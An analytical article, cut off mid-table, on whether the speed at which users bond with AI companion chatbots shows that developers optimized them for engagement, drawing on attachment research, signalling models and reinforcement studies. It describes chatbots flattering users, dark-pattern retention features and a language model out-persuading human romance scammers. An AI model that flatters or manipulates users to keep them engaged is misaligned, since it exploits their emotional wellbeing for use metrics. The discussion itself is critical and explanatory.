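# Can the pace of growing user attachment reveal whether an AI is optimizing for engagement?

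## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to for friendship, romance or emotional support. Many users grow attached to them, some within days and others over several months. The companies that run these chatbots usually earn more when people use them more, so critics suspect that this attachment arises partly because the chatbots are designed to keep people coming back. Outsiders seldom see how a company trains its chatbots, but they can see how users behave, including how quickly they grow attached, and may try to infer the design from that.

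Imagine two users of the same app. Ana installs it on a Monday after a breakup, and by Thursday she is confiding in it every night and sleeping badly when the service is down. Ben installs it to practise his Spanish, starts chatting about his day, and realises in the third month that he would miss it. The developer and its incentives are the same in both cases, so most of the difference between three days and three months probably comes from the users: Ana's breakup and Ben's initial indifference. The app may also have adapted to each of them, but neither story alone shows whether it did. The stories therefore don't justify saying, as many people would, that the app hooked Ana while Ben simply made a friend. A more serious version of the inference would require comparing many users to see whether attachment typically grows at a different pace when a developer has optimized the chatbot for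 use.

### Companion apps and engagement

A companion app is a chatbot product designed for an ongoing friendship, romance or supportive relationship with the user, such as Replika or Character.AI. People also form such bonds with general-purpose assistants, so *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category". *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Of these posts, 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, and only 1.6% mentioned one with Replika. Replika users have their own forum, which exaggerates the gap, but the posts still show that people form these bonds without a companion app.

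Engagement is measured use of a product, such as messages sent, minutes spent, or days on which the user returns. Retention is the share of users still active after a given time, and churn is the share who have left. Engagement optimization means training, selecting or designing a system to increase measured use, whether or not the user benefits. It is not necessarily harmful, since an app can increase its use by being more helpful.

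### Attachment, and the dispute over the word

Psychologists use "attachment" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, where it means fondness. Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers, and researchers later extended it to adults. In this theory, attachment has four markers. A person seeks to stay close to the attachment figure (proximity maintenance), suffers when contact ends (separation distress), turns to the figure for comfort (safe haven), and gets from the figure the security to go out and do other things (secure base).

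In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of AI companions show all four. For proximity, De Freitas cites a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. The evidence for separation distress includes the sadness users expressed on Reddit after Replika's maker removed erotic role-play. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. Several studies support the safe haven, including experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger. In another study, however, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot.

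The evidence is weakest for the secure base, as De Freitas acknowledges. One six-week study found that students who used a wellness chatbot felt more connected to their university than students who had not received it. This is a benefit beyond the chatbot itself, but it does not establish that the students ventured out because they had the chatbot to come back to.

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues were more sceptical in their review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they judged the studies not to show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They object that researchers use "attachment" to mean liking, frequent use, friendly company, or the one-sided tie that a fan has to a celebrity. They also separate dependence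 from addiction. Someone who relies on a chatbot for reassurance does not necessarily have a disorder; problematic use involves losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or carrying on despite real harm.

The records of the review's original database search did not survive, so the team had to rebuild the set of studies, which is not exhaustive. The set also stops at 2025, while the mourning research that De Freitas relies on was published in a journal in 2026. The two positions are closer than they sound. De Freitas gathers the four markers from different samples, which does not show that the same people have all four. Impram and colleagues apply the strict definition and find that the literature does not meet it.

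The dispute matters for pace because measuring pace requires choosing what to plot against time. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial on disrupted AI relationships, describes a 15-item "AI Attachment Scale" whose three parts cover emotional closeness, the replacement of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. A user's score on such a scale could rise for months without any increase in separation distress. Growth in one marker, or in scores on a questionnaire with "attachment" in its name, therefore does not by itself show how fast attachment is growing.

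### Four routes to engagement optimization

The most direct way to optimize for engagement is to train on engagement signals. The developer records which replies led users to write again or return the next day, trains a model to predict this from a reply's text, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Some developers have documented doing this. The optimization is intentional because someone chose the target, but nobody has to instruct the chatbot to be affectionate. If affectionate replies bring users back, training will make them more common.

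A company can also train an AI without optimizing for engagement and then select for engagement afterwards. In an A/B test, the company gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. Engineers may have written the versions for unrelated reasons, such as to give the product a longer memory or a lighter tone. If the company keeps whichever version retains the most users, and does this thirty times, the product drifts towards whatever retains people. The company intended to increase retention, but perhaps nobody there knows why the versions it kept retained more users.

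Designers also add some features by hand, and these are closest to what people mean when they call a bond engineered. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) audited five popular companion apps and found that Replika, Linky and Paradot all give users virtual currency for opening the app each day. Even for these features, the auditors did not try to prove a motive. They define a dark pattern as an interface that steers users to the designer's benefit and their own detriment, whatever the designer intended.

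Finally, higher use can be a by-product of training on users' approval. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. People like to hear that they are right. According to *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, labels that reward affirmation teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. *CompanionBench* (2026), which presents a test of emotional companionship, describes a loop in which training rewards warmth, single-score evaluations reward it again, and warmth becomes a substitute for substance. If people then return more often to a chatbot that flatters them, use rises although nobody aimed for it, so the case counts as engagement optimization only by its result.

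These routes can end in the same behaviour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected users' explanations of why ChatGPT flatters them. Many called the flattery a by-product of training on human approval, and many others attributed the same kind of reply to a deliberate business decision to keep users. Asking whether a bond was engineered can therefore mean asking whether anyone intended it or whether the process that shaped the chatbot pushed towards it. Users' behaviour might be evidence about the process, but evidence of intent would come from internal documents and testimony.

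### Three things called pace

"Pace" can mean how fast the user's attachment grows, how soon the chatbot produces messages that profess closeness, or how fast use rises. People switch between these meanings, but one can be fast while another is slow in the same app. In all five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, characters claimed a connection with the user very soon after the first exchange. Yet Replika, Linky and Paradot also track the relationship in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character, so the designers have spread part of the intimacy out over time.

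Rising use is the easiest of the three to measure, but it is a poor substitute for attachment. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 young adults who had had a romantic relationship with an AI. One woman's conversations grew from about two hours to the whole day, from waking until she fell asleep. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, a survey of long-term users in China, found a standardized association of 0.438 between frequency of use and emotional attachment. If we treat that figure as a simple correlation, frequency accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in attachment. Enjoyment is no better a guide to attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran randomized trials with relationship-seeking chatbots, whose behaviour invites a personal bond. Over four weeks, these chatbots became less appealing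 while markers of attachment grew.

Quick intimacy does not necessarily mean quick attachment. A young man in Chen and Hiniker's study called intimacy with an AI "instant, immediate, and very easy" compared with the effort real people demand, but once his exams were over, he found he no longer needed the AI.

An attachment is also hard to date because the user may not notice it forming. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, but 11.8% acknowledged using AI for companionship. Ben's three months may be how long he took to become attached or to notice that he was.

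### Two readings of slow growth

The innocent reading, as it may be called, is that if a bond took months to form, probably nobody engineered it. The best argument for this reading is that a company that profits from use has every reason to create the bond early, before the user loses interest and leaves. If the bond comes late, the company's tools for creating it were probably absent or weak. Slow growth can also be explained without reference to the company. Social Penetration Theory, which *Tailored to you* (2026) traces to Altman and Taylor in 1973, holds that people grow close as they disclose more to each other, about more topics and in greater depth. This takes time between humans, and there is no obvious reason why it should take none with a chatbot.

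Some users hold a similar view. One member of the Reddit forum wrote that the connection with an AI companion "developed slowly, over time" out of creative projects, without anyone looking for romance. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classed 10.2% of posts as describing an unintended start and 6.5% as describing a deliberate one, and they use the phrase "organic evolution". But only about one post in six mentioned how the relationship began, and members of a stigmatized group have a reason to stress that they didn't seek it out. More importantly, these users report that they themselves had no plan, and their memories of falling in love are not evidence of whether the developer had one.

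Relationship researchers have a theory that could explain growing attachment without engagement optimization, though they don't draw that conclusion themselves. In *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022), interviews with 25 Replika users over 12 weeks indicated that bonds formed gradually, with substantial variation, and mostly as predicted by Social Penetration Theory, which holds that relationships deepen through self-disclosure. *My Chatbot Companion* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same kind of bond, noted a "rapid onset of affective exploration". Neither finding concerns how the developer tuned the chatbot. Disclosure doesn't rule out engineering either, because a designer can encourage it. Replika, for example, has a "diary" in the character's voice, with entries that seem to prompt the user to share more.

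The rival view, the retention reading, is that a competent designer would aim for slow growth in attachment. Subscriptions bring in revenue every month, so a user who stays for two years is worth more than one who becomes attached in three days and loses interest in three weeks. A company that optimizes for long-run use should therefore prefer a bond that deepens gradually, with features such as a memory that fills up, levels to climb and a small reward each morning. An automated process that selects for retention at six months would favour the same features, even if no one had thought of them.

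Designers imply something like this when they build relationship levels, although a design is weaker evidence of their aims than a statement would be. Among the critics, De Freitas argues that companion apps typically make their money from engagement and so have an incentive to make leaving hard, for instance through emotional appeals when the user says goodbye. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026) reports University of British Columbia research suggesting that design could be partly to blame for addictive use. The Center for Humane Technology, an industry critic, has taken up the phrase "attachment hacking" in its conversation with the researcher Zak Stein. These critics argue about incentives and harm, and none of them rests the case on slow growth. But if they are right about the incentives, a company can't defend its app by pointing out that attachment grows slowly.

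### How much an observation can change the odds

A likelihood ratio puts the disagreement in a form that evidence could settle. It states how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival:

likelihood ratio = P(slow growth, if the app is optimized) ÷ P(slow growth, if it is not)

Updating means multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. Suppose someone puts the odds that an app is optimized for engagement at 1 to 1, then learns that a typical user took months to become attached. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 60% of attached users become attached slowly whether or not the app is optimized. The ratio is 60/60, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. A thousand more slow users would not change the odds either, because each would also multiply them by 1.

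Slow growth is evidence that an app is not optimized for engagement only if it is less common among attached users of optimized apps than among attached users of other apps. If it occurred in 30% of the first group and 60% of the second, the ratio would be one half, and the probability that the app is optimized would fall from 50% to 33%. If the figures were 80% and 60%, the ratio would be 4/3, and the probability would rise to 57%, making slow growth mild evidence of optimization. Someone who cites slow growth to clear an app therefore has to show that it is rarer when developers optimize, while someone who only disputes that inference needs to show just that it is about as common.

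## Why slow courtship can signal good faith between people, and whether it can for software

Many people treat slowness as a sign of sincerity in others. In *Everyone Says Them* (2026), an interview study of gay dating-app users in China, 15 participants said they grew wary when emotional intensity ran ahead of mutual understanding, for instance when a new match told them they were "different from other people". Some deliberately slowed things down, and one reasoned that if the other person cools off right away, "that actually says a lot". Biologists and economists have modelled why this test can work, and their assumptions also show when it would fail.

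### Why a bad suitor gives up sooner

Seymour and Sozou (2009), in *Duration of courtship effort as a costly signal*, treat courtship as a game of no fixed length between a male and a female. From her point of view, the male is either good or bad, depending on his physical condition or on whether he will help raise the young. She gains from mating with a good male and loses from mating with a bad one, but she can't observe which he is. Both lose something for as long as courtship lasts, and it ends when either of them quits or she accepts him.

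The model also assumes that a good male gains more from mating, relative to what he loses with each day of courtship, than a bad male does. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose any suitor loses 1 unit for each week he courts, and the female has a 10% chance of accepting him in any week that he persists. If mating is worth 20 units to a good male, another week brings him an expected gain of 2 units, which is more than the 1 he loses, so he stays. If mating is worth 5 units to a bad male, his expected gain is only half a unit, so he does better to quit.

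Even if some bad males hold out for a while, good males make up a growing share of those who remain, as long as bad males quit at a higher rate. Delaying lowers the female's risk of accepting a bad male, though it takes time and can't eliminate the risk.

The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose 100 exploiters and 100 sincere partners each begin courting someone, and each week 30% of the remaining exploiters and 5% of the remaining sincere partners give up. After six weeks, about 12 exploiters and 74 sincere partners are left, so the probability that a remaining suitor is sincere has risen from 50% to about 86%. Each week multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so a single week raises the probability only to 58%. If both groups quit at the same rate, the probability stays at 50% however long the suitor persists.

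Gifts can also signal good faith. *Costly but worthless gifts facilitate courtship* (Sozou and Seymour, 2005) models a male who offers a gift and a female who decides whether to accept it and then whether to mate with him. The gift that works best in the model costs him a lot but is worthless to her. The expense makes the gift a credible sign of his intentions or quality, and the gift's lack of value to her deters a "gold-digger", who would accept something valuable with no intention of mating.

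### Starting with small stakes

Economists have studied a related precaution, risking little at first. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) describes two partners who are unsure of each other's motives and jointly set the stakes of their relationship, starting low and raising them over time. Watson gives the example of arms treaties, which countries tend to reach in phases because one huge agreement would be disastrous for the side that kept it if the other cheated. Starting small can lead a partner who was going to cheat anyway to do so early, when the other has little to lose.

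*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) presents a later version of the model that shows the role of patience most clearly. In each period one player, the principal, decides how much to entrust to the other, the agent, who then cooperates or betrays. Betrayal ends the relationship. At full trust, cooperation gives the agent a payoff of ∆ per period, equal to the length of the period, while betrayal gives a lump sum x. Both players multiply a payoff by a discount factor δ for each period they wait for it. Cooperating forever is therefore worth ∆/(1 − δ), and an agent is a good type if x is no larger than that.

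In this model, "good" means only that an agent gains more from cooperating than from betraying. With periods of one week and a discount factor of 0.95, the threshold is 20 weeks' worth of cooperation. An agent who could gain 15 weeks' worth by betraying is good, and one who could gain 30 is bad and must eventually betray. If the discount factor rises to 0.98, the threshold rises to 50, and the agent tempted by 30 now counts as good, though only its patience has changed.

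Hua and Watson also point out that if the principal is going to raise the stakes quickly, a bad agent does better to behave well at first and betray later, when there is more to take. The principal therefore can't both weed out bad agents at low stakes and move to high stakes soon.

*The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) restates a simpler model that Ghosh and Ray published in 1996. Anyone can leave a partner and find a new one who knows nothing of their past. Some people are patient, and the rest are completely myopic, always taking the largest immediate gain. A small test is enough to expose a myopic partner, much as a lender might make a new client a small "testing loan", and two patient people who pass it can cooperate fully from the next period. The model works only if enough people are myopic. If there were too few, new partners would skip the test,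 and a patient person could cheat and lose little by starting again elsewhere.

These models treat patience differently, but in all of them those acting in bad faith are less willing to wait. Ghosh and Ray's cheats put no weight on the future. Hua and Watson's bad agents discount the future at the same rate as everyone else, but a larger temptation makes them "essentially less patient". Seymour and Sozou's bad suitor has less to gain for each day of courting. This doesn't imply that a sincere relationship has to take months, since one successful test is enough in Ghosh and Ray's model.

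### Human exploiters who can wait

The test fails against human exploiters who are patient. In romance-baiting scams, criminals court a victim online before steering them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in or around such operations. Operators spend weeks or months becoming part of the victim's daily routine and introduce the subject of money gradually. Once the victim invests, the scammers show early gains and often allow real withdrawals. A cautious victim who starts with a small sum will therefore see the scammer pass the test, as Hua and Watson would expect of a bad agent who anticipates higher stakes. Losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a long courtship can still be profitable.

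Even in scams, slow courtship protects some people, because building trust takes so much labour that operators drop targets who seem to have little money or seem hard to manipulate. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

Language models could remove much of the effort that slow courtship requires. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants chat for a week with two partners, one a human operator and the other a language model. The participants believed both were human. They trusted the model more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human's. The trial was small and much shorter than a real scam, but it suggests that software can do the patient work of building trust.

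Companion apps differ from these scams in that users normally know they are talking to software and the company usually wants them to stay. But the scams show that people acting in bad faith can also be patient when the reward is large enough or waiting is easy enough, so a slow pace does not by itself prove good faith.

### What waiting costs a chatbot

*Does female control and male mating system predict courtship investment*, a study of five widow spider species, describes how courting males use energy and give up chances to forage or mate with others. A human suitor faces similar limits, since an evening spent with one person can't be spent with anyone else.

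A chatbot can talk to Ana and Ben at the same time without taking any time away from Ana. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study said they became more invested partly because their companion was always available and demanded little effort. One said it responded whenever she wrote. If Ana tried the dating-app test and stayed away for a week to see whether the chatbot became less warm, it would probably greet her the same way when she returned. She would learn almost nothing about the developer's motives, because a chatbot built to benefit her and one built to retain her could both do this.

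Lie-Panis and Hilbe, in *Cooperation investments*, model what happens to a signal when it takes this little effort. In their model, people can make an upfront investment to become better partners, and observers can see whether they did. If the required investment is large enough to deter impatient cheats, only future-oriented people make it, so it signals good intent. If it is too small, both types invest and observers can't tell them apart, which game theorists call a pooling equilibrium. With the values used in their simulations, the signal can separate the types when the investment is between 0.25 and 1.5 times the benefit a person gets from being trusted once. Below 0.25, everyone invests. Their examples of such investments include taking the time to learn about a partner's hobbies. A chatbot with a memory feature can store Ben's hobbies the first time he mentions them and bring them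 up for years.

Job applications provide direct evidence that software can weaken a signal that depends on effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that, before language models, workers on an online labour platform who put more effort into an application tailored it better to the job. Among applications written with the platform's AI tool, those that took more effort were less well tailored, although tailoring was better on average at every level of effort. Even among applications written without the tool, effort predicted tailoring less well than before. Similarly, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) argues that the effort of putting affection into words helps show that it is sincere, so readers who know that AI helped with a warm message learn less from it about the sender.

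A subscription also changes the incentive to quit, because the user pays during the courtship. In the simplified courtship example, a suitor quits when the expected benefit of another week no longer justifies the effort. A company whose subscribers pay more than they cost to serve has no reason to quit, whatever its motives, because another week brings in money even if the user never becomes attached.

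Persistence could even count slightly against sincerity. A developer who cared mainly about Ben's welfare might have the chatbot suggest breaks or encourage him to practise his Spanish with people instead. Suppose such a chatbot steps back from 5% of its remaining users each week, while one optimized for engagement never does. If Ben's chatbot hasn't stepped back after six weeks, the probability that it is the sincere kind falls from 50% to 42%.

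The small-stakes test also reveals less about a software company, because it exposes partners who take what they can and leave, whereas a company that profits from continued use gains by staying. If that use harms the user, the harm accumulates without any single act of betrayal. A company could still behave like the patient cheat in Hua and Watson's model, for example by raising prices once users are too attached to leave, but its good conduct in the first months would not show whether it planned to.

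### When a company can't afford to wait

Waiting does cost a company money. Every reply uses computing power, and free users bring in no subscription revenue. Because free service is a valuable gift, it attracts people who enjoy the chatbot but don't intend to pay, the equivalent of Sozou and Seymour's gold-diggers. Measured retention curves also show that many users leave early. If 20% of users who are not yet attached leave each week, a company whose chatbot takes eight weeks to create a bond would lose about five in six users before the bond formed. A start-up that is short of cash, or needs to show investors rapid growth, may not be able to wait that long.

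This is a reasonable defence of the innocent reading, but it depends on the company's impatience, because computing costs alone don't separate good developers from bad ones. Both can buy computing power at much the same price. Courtship costs deter Seymour and Sozou's bad suitor because he gains less from success relative to those costs. With companion apps, the bad developer may gain more. The company that makes the most money from attached users can afford to court each of them for longest, and high costs might first drive out a developer who earns little from attachment.

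### Patient and impatient optimizers

Whether engagement optimization produces fast or slow bonding therefore depends partly on how much weight the optimizer (the company, or the automated process it uses to tune the chatbot) gives to the future. Suppose a company can build one of two versions. The fast version attaches users in the first week and earns $10 a week from each user, but they tire of it and leave after six weeks. The slow version takes months to create a bond and earns $4 a week from each user for a year.

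If the company values a dollar next week at 99 cents today, a user is worth about $59 on the fast version and about $163 on the slow one. If it values next week's dollar at 80 cents, perhaps because it may run out of money or because users often leave before a bond can form, those values fall to $37 and $20. The company's preference switches at about 92 cents. An impatient optimizer should therefore tend to produce fast bonding and a patient one slow bonding, even though both optimize for more use.

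A company and the process that tunes its chatbot can have different time horizons. The company may want subscribers to stay for years but train the chatbot on whether users send another message, because it can collect that information within minutes. The training then favours whatever prompts another message within minutes, and the company's long-term interest has little influence unless someone also measures long-term retention. An automated process that selects versions by how many users remain after six months has a longer time horizon, even if the managers who set it up want quick results.

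An optimizer can also combine the two strategies. It might use immediate warmth to keep people from leaving in the first week, then add features that deepen the bond over months. Replika, Linky and Paradot already contain elements of both, with their instant professions of closeness and their relationship levels.

The likelihood ratio depends on how many optimizers are patient. Suppose, as before, that slow growth occurs in 60% of attached users when nobody has optimized the app, and that it occurs in 80% when the optimizer is patient and 20% when the optimizer is impatient. If all optimizers are impatient, learning that a typical user became attached slowly lowers the probability of optimization from 50% to 25%, and the innocent reading is right. If half are patient, the probability falls only to 45%. It stays at 50% if two thirds are patient and rises to 57% if all are. The same observation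 can therefore count for or against an app, depending on how far ahead companies of its kind look when they optimize.

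## Experiments on rewards, effort and habits

A patient company may prefer attachment to grow slowly, but it still needs a way to make it grow. Psychologists have studied how behaviour changes when people or animals receive rewards on different schedules, put in more effort, or repeat an action every day. Their subjects were mostly animals, students and gym members, so the results apply to Ana and Ben only by analogy. The experiments can still show how fast each process usually works and how much a designer might control its speed.

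### Schedules of reward

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner set out the main kinds in *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). Ratio schedules depend on the number of responses, and interval schedules depend on time. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a pigeon might get food after every tenth peck. On a variable-ratio schedule, it gets food after ten pecks on average, but the number varies unpredictably. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first peck after a set time, say one minute, earns food, and earlier pecks earn nothing. A variable-interval schedule works the same way, but with an unpredictable wait.

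Slot machines pay out on something like a variable-ratio schedule. Checking the letterbox is closer to a variable-interval schedule, because looking more often doesn't bring more post. Some companion apps give users virtual currency for opening them each day, which is roughly a fixed-interval reward.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which compares its own study design with gambling, notes that variable-ratio reward schedules produce behaviour that is more persistent than under fixed schedules and slower to fade once rewards stop. The finding is about unpredictable rewards, so it isn't specific to gambling.

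How long a behaviour persists is a separate matter from how quickly it is learned. A learner rewarded for every response usually picks up the behaviour in fewer responses than one rewarded only some of the time, because each response shows again that the behaviour works. Comparing a chatbot to a slot machine is therefore a claim about how hard it is to stop using it, and doesn't imply that the bond formed quickly. If the comparison holds, the bond might even have started more slowly.

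### Persistence after the rewards stop

Behaviour that earned only occasional rewards tends to outlast behaviour that earned a reward every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes the usual two-phase test. In the first phase, subjects learn that a response brings a reward, either always or only sometimes. In the second, the experimenter stops or reduces the rewards and records how long the subjects keep responding.

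One explanation is that subjects give up after missing a certain number of expected rewards. Suppose a rat quits after missing ten. If every press of a lever used to bring food, the rat will quit after ten presses without food. If only one press in five did, it will quit after about 50, because it takes that many presses to miss ten expected rewards.

*Avian Emotions* calls the effect ubiquitous across many species and gives another explanation for it when training trials are closely spaced. An animal that sometimes goes unrewarded learns to respond while it still remembers the last failure, so the start of extinction feels familiar, whereas an animal that has always been rewarded has never had to continue after a failure. By analogy, a user whose chatbot has often been dull may have learned to keep writing through dull stretches.

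The evidence in people is thinner. According to *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD*, researchers have tested the effect mainly in animals. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites a study in which frequent gamblers kept responding longer than recreational gamblers after rewards ended, but the same study called the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling sparse. Long exposure to slot machines might explain the difference, but it might equally be that persistent people are more likely to become frequent gamblers.

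Some results point the other way. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes an experiment by McComas and colleagues in which undergraduates clicked buttons on a screen to earn points that they could exchange for money. Points became available at unpredictable intervals averaging 30 seconds. One button gave 8 points and the other gave 1 when the background was yellow, and they gave 2 points and 1 point when it was green. After the points stopped, two of the three participants persisted longer with the yellow background, where the rewards had been larger.

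An experiment with three people can't settle much, and this one varied the size of the rewards, whereas tests of the partial reinforcement effect vary how often rewards come. But the result fits behavioural momentum theory, which holds that behaviour resists disruption more in a setting that has provided richer rewards. For chatbots, the partial reinforcement effect suggests that people would hold on longest to one that was only sometimes warm, while momentum theory suggests they would do so with one that was generously warm.

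### Starting generously and spacing out the rewards

Trainers can combine quick learning with persistence by thinning the reward schedule. They reward every response at first, then every second or third, and then fewer still, often at unpredictable points. They have to make the change gradually, because a learner who suddenly has to work much harder for each reward may stop altogether.

A chatbot could in principle get a user to send more messages in the same way, by being reliably affectionate for a week and then making its most affectionate replies rarer. Suppose Ana keeps writing each night until she has had ten replies that move her. If every reply moves her, she sends 10 messages. If one in three does, she sends about 30, and if one in ten does, about 100. Her use would rise tenfold over several weeks, although she would still get only ten moving replies a night. Someone who saw only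 her message count might mistake this for a slowly deepening bond.

This hypothetical example assumes that Ana doesn't give up or lower her target. It also shows why a thinned schedule doesn't produce a single pace of growth. The behaviour forms quickly while rewards are dense, but use can keep rising slowly for weeks afterwards.

### What varies when a chatbot always replies

If the reward is getting an answer, a chatbot that replies to every message rewards its users on the simplest schedule, a fixed ratio of one. If the partial reinforcement account is right, they should quickly learn to write to it and stop fairly soon if it goes silent. A friend who answers only some texts would be more like the slot machine.

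However, replies vary in quality. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same confession from Ana might get a bland reply one evening and a moving one the next. If she values the moving replies, her rewards arrive after an unpredictable number of messages, as on a variable-ratio schedule. Many chatbots also let the user request another version of a reply. This is closer to a slot machine, because each request takes little effort and might produce something better.

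But this variation doesn't reveal engagement optimization, because a chatbot that nobody has tuned for engagement also produces replies of varying quality. An optimizer could change how often the best replies appear, or make them depend on how long the user has been writing. An observer would need to compare replies across many conversations to detect this.

What counts as a reward also depends on the user. Suppose Ana wants comfort, and an agreeable chatbot can give her some in almost every message. Ben wants to improve his Spanish, and perhaps one reply in five teaches him something new. The same chatbot would put Ana on a nearly continuous reinforcement schedule and Ben on a partial one. From reinforcement research, we would expect Ana to pick up the habit of writing sooner, and perhaps Ben to persist longer if the useful replies stop, even though the developer treated them both the same.

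Research on heavy users points more to abundant rewards than to unpredictable ones. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) identified instant feedback and agreeable replies as design elements contributing to chatbot addiction. It classifies such addiction as an emerging type of behavioural addiction, which Impram and colleagues thought the evidence didn't justify. The study did not assign people to chatbots with different reward schedules, and there seem to be no experiments that do this and then withdraw the rewards to see who keeps writing. The claim that chatbots keep people using them through variable reinforcement therefore remains an analogy.

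SARA, an app that isn't a chatbot, provides some practical evidence. It asks people aged 14 to 24 daily questions about substance use. In *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions*, Rabbi, Philyaw-Kotov and colleagues (2016) describe how they designed its incentives using operant conditioning, the branch of learning theory that deals with rewards and punishments for voluntary behaviour. Over 30 days, participants answered about as regularly as those in earlier studies that had paid nearly seven times as much.

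This suggests that designed rewards can sustain daily use of an app for at least a month, although a comparison with earlier studies can't show which incentive was responsible. Rabbi and colleagues also found that turning operant conditioning into app features was "far from straightforward", even though its concepts are well specified and the evidence for it is strong. They had to rework the features repeatedly in response to users' reactions and practical constraints. A company that wanted users to grow attached at a particular pace would probably face the same difficulty, and might do better to test many designs than to derive one from theory.

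### Liking what was hard to get

People also tend to value things more after working or suffering for them. In the classic experiment, described in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills studied 63 college women who had agreed to join discussions about the psychology of sex. They randomly assigned 21 to each of three groups. Women in the severe group first had to pass an "embarrassment test" by reading 12 obscene words and two vivid sexual passages aloud to the experimenter. Those in the mild group read five tamer words, such as "virgin", and those in the control group joined without a test.

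Every woman then listened to the same recording, which she believed was a live discussion by the group she had just joined. Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could, with speakers who mumbled about the sexual behaviour of lower animals and contradicted themselves. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales that ran from 0 to 15. The severe group gave an average total of 195.3 out of 255, compared with 171.1 in the mild group and 166.7 in the control group. The severe test therefore raised ratings by about 1.4 points per scale compared with the mild test. The small difference between the mild and control groups could easily have been chance.

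Aronson and Mills tested an explanation from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash and try to reduce it. A woman who had endured an embarrassing test to join a boring group could decide either that the test hadn't been so bad or that the group was better than it seemed. The severe test was hard to play down, so she raised her opinion of the group. Women who took the mild test had endured too little to need to justify it.

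Random assignment was essential because people who are keen to join a club will put up with more to get in. The same problem affects any attempt to find effort justification among chatbot users. If the users who spend longest writing a backstory for their companion are also the most attached, they may have been the most enthusiastic from the start.

Later researchers questioned whether suffering caused the higher ratings. The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* lists several rival explanations. The sexual passages may have intrigued the women, the tame discussion may have come as a relief, or it may have seemed pleasant only by contrast with the test. To rule out several such explanations, Gerard and Mathewson replaced the sexual material with another unpleasant experience in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). Their results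 supported the original finding.

Other replications found limits to the effect. In *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes* (1974), women liked the group most after a severe initiation, but men did not and were least interested in continuing after one. In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (2013), Kamau repeated the experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them an extra reward for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether they received the reward.

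A recent failure to replicate a different dissonance experiment makes the theory less secure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that a team across many laboratories repeated a 1983 study of induced compliance and did not find the expected result. In such studies, people argue for a position they don't hold, and researchers see whether their attitudes shift towards it. But Sleegers et al. (2024), in *When replication fails*, stress that they set out to test one major experimental method, not to refute the theory. Their result doesn't show that severe initiations fail to increase liking.

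Even if the initiation effect is real, most companion apps don't require anything comparable. Ana can install one in a few minutes, and the users whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed valued how little their companions required of them. Their experience is closest to that of the mild group, whose ratings were no better than those of women who had done nothing. Effort justification also gives no reason to expect attachment to build over months, because the women who showed it changed their view of the group within a single session.

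### Building something and keeping it

Effort can also increase the value of an ordinary object. In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) named this after the furniture company whose customers assemble what they buy. In their first experiment, some students assembled a plain storage box and others inspected an identical preassembled one. Each student then bid for the box, and the experimenters drew a price at random. Students who had bid at least that price paid it and took the box home. Since the bid didn't set the price, nobody could gain by bidding less than the box was worth to them.

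| What people built | People in the experiment | Average bid by builders | Average bid for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48, from people given a finished box |
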